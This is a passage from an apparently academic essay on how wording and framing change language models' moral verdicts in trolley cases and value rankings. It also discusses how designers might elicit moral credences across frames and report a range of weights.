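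The figures for changed instructions overstate how unstable the verdicts are. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva balanced the sample for this test so that each kind of verdict was equally common, although more than half of the verdicts in the full collection blamed the other party. Those verdicts were by far the steadiest (9% changed after edits to the text, compared with 54% of verdicts that nobody was at fault), so the balanced sample contains a larger share of fragile cases than the forum does. The 55% average for free replies also depends on another model's classification of the replies, and human reviewers agreed on only 66% of those.

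Some changes in the table don't matter to the person asking, since a verdict can move from "the other party" to "nobody" and still clear the narrator. Changes to the text altered 12.4% of all verdicts, and 58% of those alterations (about 7% of all verdicts) reversed whether the narrator was to blame. Models that reason at length before answering were also affected, and four of them, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed about 19% of their verdicts in the balanced sample.

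### Trolley verdicts and rankings of values

Trolley cases raise an extra difficulty because a model may decline to answer. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to pull the lever in Switch. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so 99.2% of the time. On Push, the figures were 0% and 40.1%. The paper suggested that better reasoning might make models more utilitarian.

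In March 2026, Himmelreich repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o3 in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* He then varied the prompt, with 100 answers for each version. The original prompt mentioned the trolley problem by name and asked "Should I pull the lever?" The table shows the share of "yes" answers in Switch.

| Model | Original prompt | "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | Case described in full | "Is it morally permissible?" |
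|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |

On the original prompt, GPT-4o gave no clear answer 69% of the time, so its low share of "yes" is weak evidence of any moral view. Once Himmelreich described the case in full, all four models favoured pulling the lever. On Push, the full description raised the share of "yes" from 2% to 71% for o3-mini and from 5% to 43% for o3, but GPT-4o still never said yes. Himmelreich collected GPT-4o data twice, nine days apart, and its share of "yes" on the identical prompt fell from 30% to 14%, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the safety filters around the model.

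One of these prompts changed the question itself. GPT-4o-mini almost never said that the user should push the man, but 92% of the time it said that pushing him is permissible. These answers are compatible, because an act can be permissible without being a duty. The jump from 14% to 100% for GPT-4o in Switch is better evidence of a framing effect, because the new prompt only described in full a case that the original prompt had named.

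If a designer wants a model to weigh moral considerations, its verdicts should at least fit some ranking of them. A ranking must be transitive, meaning that if violating A is worse than violating B, and violating B is worse than violating C, then violating A is worse than violating C. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven principles: authority, physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. They showed models two violations at a time, such as an injury and an act of disloyalty, and asked which was worse. Each model judged all 21 pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without reasoning.

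In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers to all the pairs fitted a single ranking. Only eight sets still fitted one when each of those answers had to be at least 90% probable. Wasson and colleagues stress how weak and unstable the order is, but random answers would fit a single ranking only about once in 400 attempts, so the models' choices have a good deal of structure.

Presentation order disturbed that structure. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping which violation came first changed the ranking or changed which answers conflicted with it. Even a swap of two adjacent items in the list of seven counted as a change, but some changes were large. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

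Averaging each model's 12 sets of choices hid all of this. In Wasson and colleagues' averages, four of the five models had a clear ranking, much like most people's, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. A designer who copied such an average into a system would be using weights that the model never showed in any one set.

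Each figure above applies to one model in one configuration, and most of those models already have successors. The figures don't establish whether a newer model will be as erratic as GPT-4o or steadier. In Huang's data, Claude Opus 5 had small biases of every kind at maximum reasoning but several clear ones with reasoning switched off, and GPT-5.6-Luna had the panel's largest hidden bias despite being one of the newest models. Designers need to test the version and settings they intend to use, and test again after updates.

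### Proposals for giving AI systems moral credences

The proposals most directly about moral theories borrow from the philosophy of moral uncertainty. In 2017, Kyle Bogosian argued that engineers should build machines that divide their credence among moral theories, because philosophers disagree too much to justify programming in just one. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman tried this in 2021 with simple simulated agents in trolley-like worlds. The agents had fixed credences in utilitarianism and deontology and chose actions by a vote between the theories. Under one voting rule, the agent's choice depended on the credences but not on how many people were on the track. Under another, which first rescaled each theory's evaluations to vary by the same amount, the choice depended on both. Ecoffet and Lehman took the credences as given, but framing effects bear on what those credences should be.

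A designer could also ask a language model to represent each theory in turn. Lee and colleagues used a similar method to select their scenarios, simulating a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. They kept a scenario only if one advocate favoured the same outcome in both versions and another favoured the opposite outcome in both. They ignored advocates who gave the same answer, yes or no, to both versions, because they took this to show a change of mind about the outcome. They did not use the panel to decide what is right, and a designer who did would have to check that each simulated advocate gives the same verdict when the wording changes.

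Other proposals avoid a single set of weights. Haas and colleagues, whom Wasson and colleagues cite, argue that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments in parallel. Wasson and colleagues' third test fits this idea because it checks whether a model's choices could come from a mixture of rankings instead of a single ranking. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed.

Developers' own documents are more general. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to treat moral questions as open, to hold calibrated uncertainty across ethical views instead of adopting one framework, and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. The constitution gives no numbers for any theory. Anthropic also asks for a strong default towards conventional behaviour that respects widely shared norms, and sets a few absolute limits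 that no argument is supposed to override.

Adjusting principles and intuitions to fit each other resembles Rawls's reflective equilibrium, so the result may likewise depend on the order in which cases are considered. Defaulting to shared norms offers some protection against this, because people's verdicts on murder or torture are far more stable than their verdicts on the Loop trolley case.

### Varying the frames and reporting a range

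A designer should first elicit each judgment under several frames and repeat some questions unchanged. This is easy with a language model. Two wordings, two orders of the options and two sets of labels make eight versions of a question, so each case needs 800 queries at the 100 answers per version that Himmelreich used. The unchanged repeats show how much the model's answers ordinarily vary. People would tire of eight versions, so a survey could show each participant two of them on different days and spread the rest across the sample.

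The second change is to report a range of weights. A single survey usually comes with a confidence interval, but that interval accounts only for chance differences in who answered and which questions they got, not for the effect of wording. If three frames yield credences of 0.55, 0.68 and 0.80 in utilitarianism, the designer should report all three, along with the frames that produced them.

Third, the designer should check whether the system's decisions stay the same across the range of credences. Push can serve as a test. If killing one person saves n others, and is as bad as w deaths on the deontological theory, the bystander should push only if their credence in utilitarianism is above w/(w + n − 1). The table gives this threshold for several invented values and shows what the range from 0.55 to 0.80 implies.

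| Lives saved | Killing is as bad as 5 deaths | 10 deaths | 20 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83: refrain | 0.91: refrain | 0.95: refrain |
| 5 | 0.56: depends on the frame | 0.71: depends on the frame | 0.83: refrain |
| 11 | 0.33: act | 0.50: act | 0.67: depends on the frame |
| 101 | 0.05: act | 0.09: act | 0.17: act |

The frame matters in three of the twelve cells, but the exchange rate between the theories matters at least as much. With five lives at stake and a credence of 0.68, the bystander should act if killing is as bad as five deaths but not if it is as bad as ten. A designer who has only guessed the exchange rate therefore gains little from precise credences. The exchange rate, like the credences, usually comes from judgments about hard cases.

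A designer can use the range of credences to estimate what better evidence about the frames would be worth. For a single decision, a designer who knows how much weight each frame deserves needs only the average credence, which is 0.68 here, because the expected value of acting rises linearly with the credence. With five lives at stake and killing as bad as ten deaths, acting has an expected value of −2.3, −0.5 and +1.2 lives at the three credences. If each frame is equally likely to be the one to trust, finding out which it is would be worth up to 0.4 lives per decision (1.2 ÷ 3). With two lives at stake it would be worth nothing, because the bystander should refrain at all three credences.

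When a decision depends on the frame, the system can hand it to a person or use a rule that doesn't depend on the disputed weights. In the kidney example, it could treat two patients as tied if their order changes within the range, and break the tie by time on the waiting list.

### Why better elicitation may change little

Many decisions won't depend on the weights. Nine of the twelve cells in the table are the same across the whole range, and Boerstler and colleagues' participants were almost unanimous on the easy kidney pairs. The difference between utilitarianism and deontology doesn't affect how a chatbot should answer most requests, and where a developer has set absolute limits or a strong default, the weights matter even less. A designer with a small budget might do better to find the few decisions that depend on the weights and elicit judgments carefully only for those.

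The more serious objection is that consistent verdicts need not be true. In Himmelreich's experiments, GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the man under any of the four prompts, and o3-mini endorsed pulling the lever every time under all four. This consistency is no reason to think either verdict is correct. GPT-4o-mini shows the problem more clearly, because it kept saying "yes" to the lever even when Himmelreich reversed what "yes" and "no" meant. Himmelreich worries that a uniform default like this, which doesn't respond to the features of a case, will reach many users who are inclined to defer to it. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi make the general point in the title of their 2026 article, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

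Developers could also train a model to answer reworded questions consistently. This is worth doing because it would remove contradictions that mislead users. But it would also remove the evidence that the model has no settled verdict on a case, without giving any reason to favor the verdict it now repeats. Developers should therefore record how much the model's answers varied before this training, and test it afterward on kinds of rewording that the training did not include.

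A language model cannot serve as an independent check on human intuitions. It learned from human writing, and people then rated its answers during further training, so it probably shares many human biases. If survey respondents judge physical harm to be worse than disloyalty and a model gives the same answer, the model's answer adds much less evidence than an independent source would.
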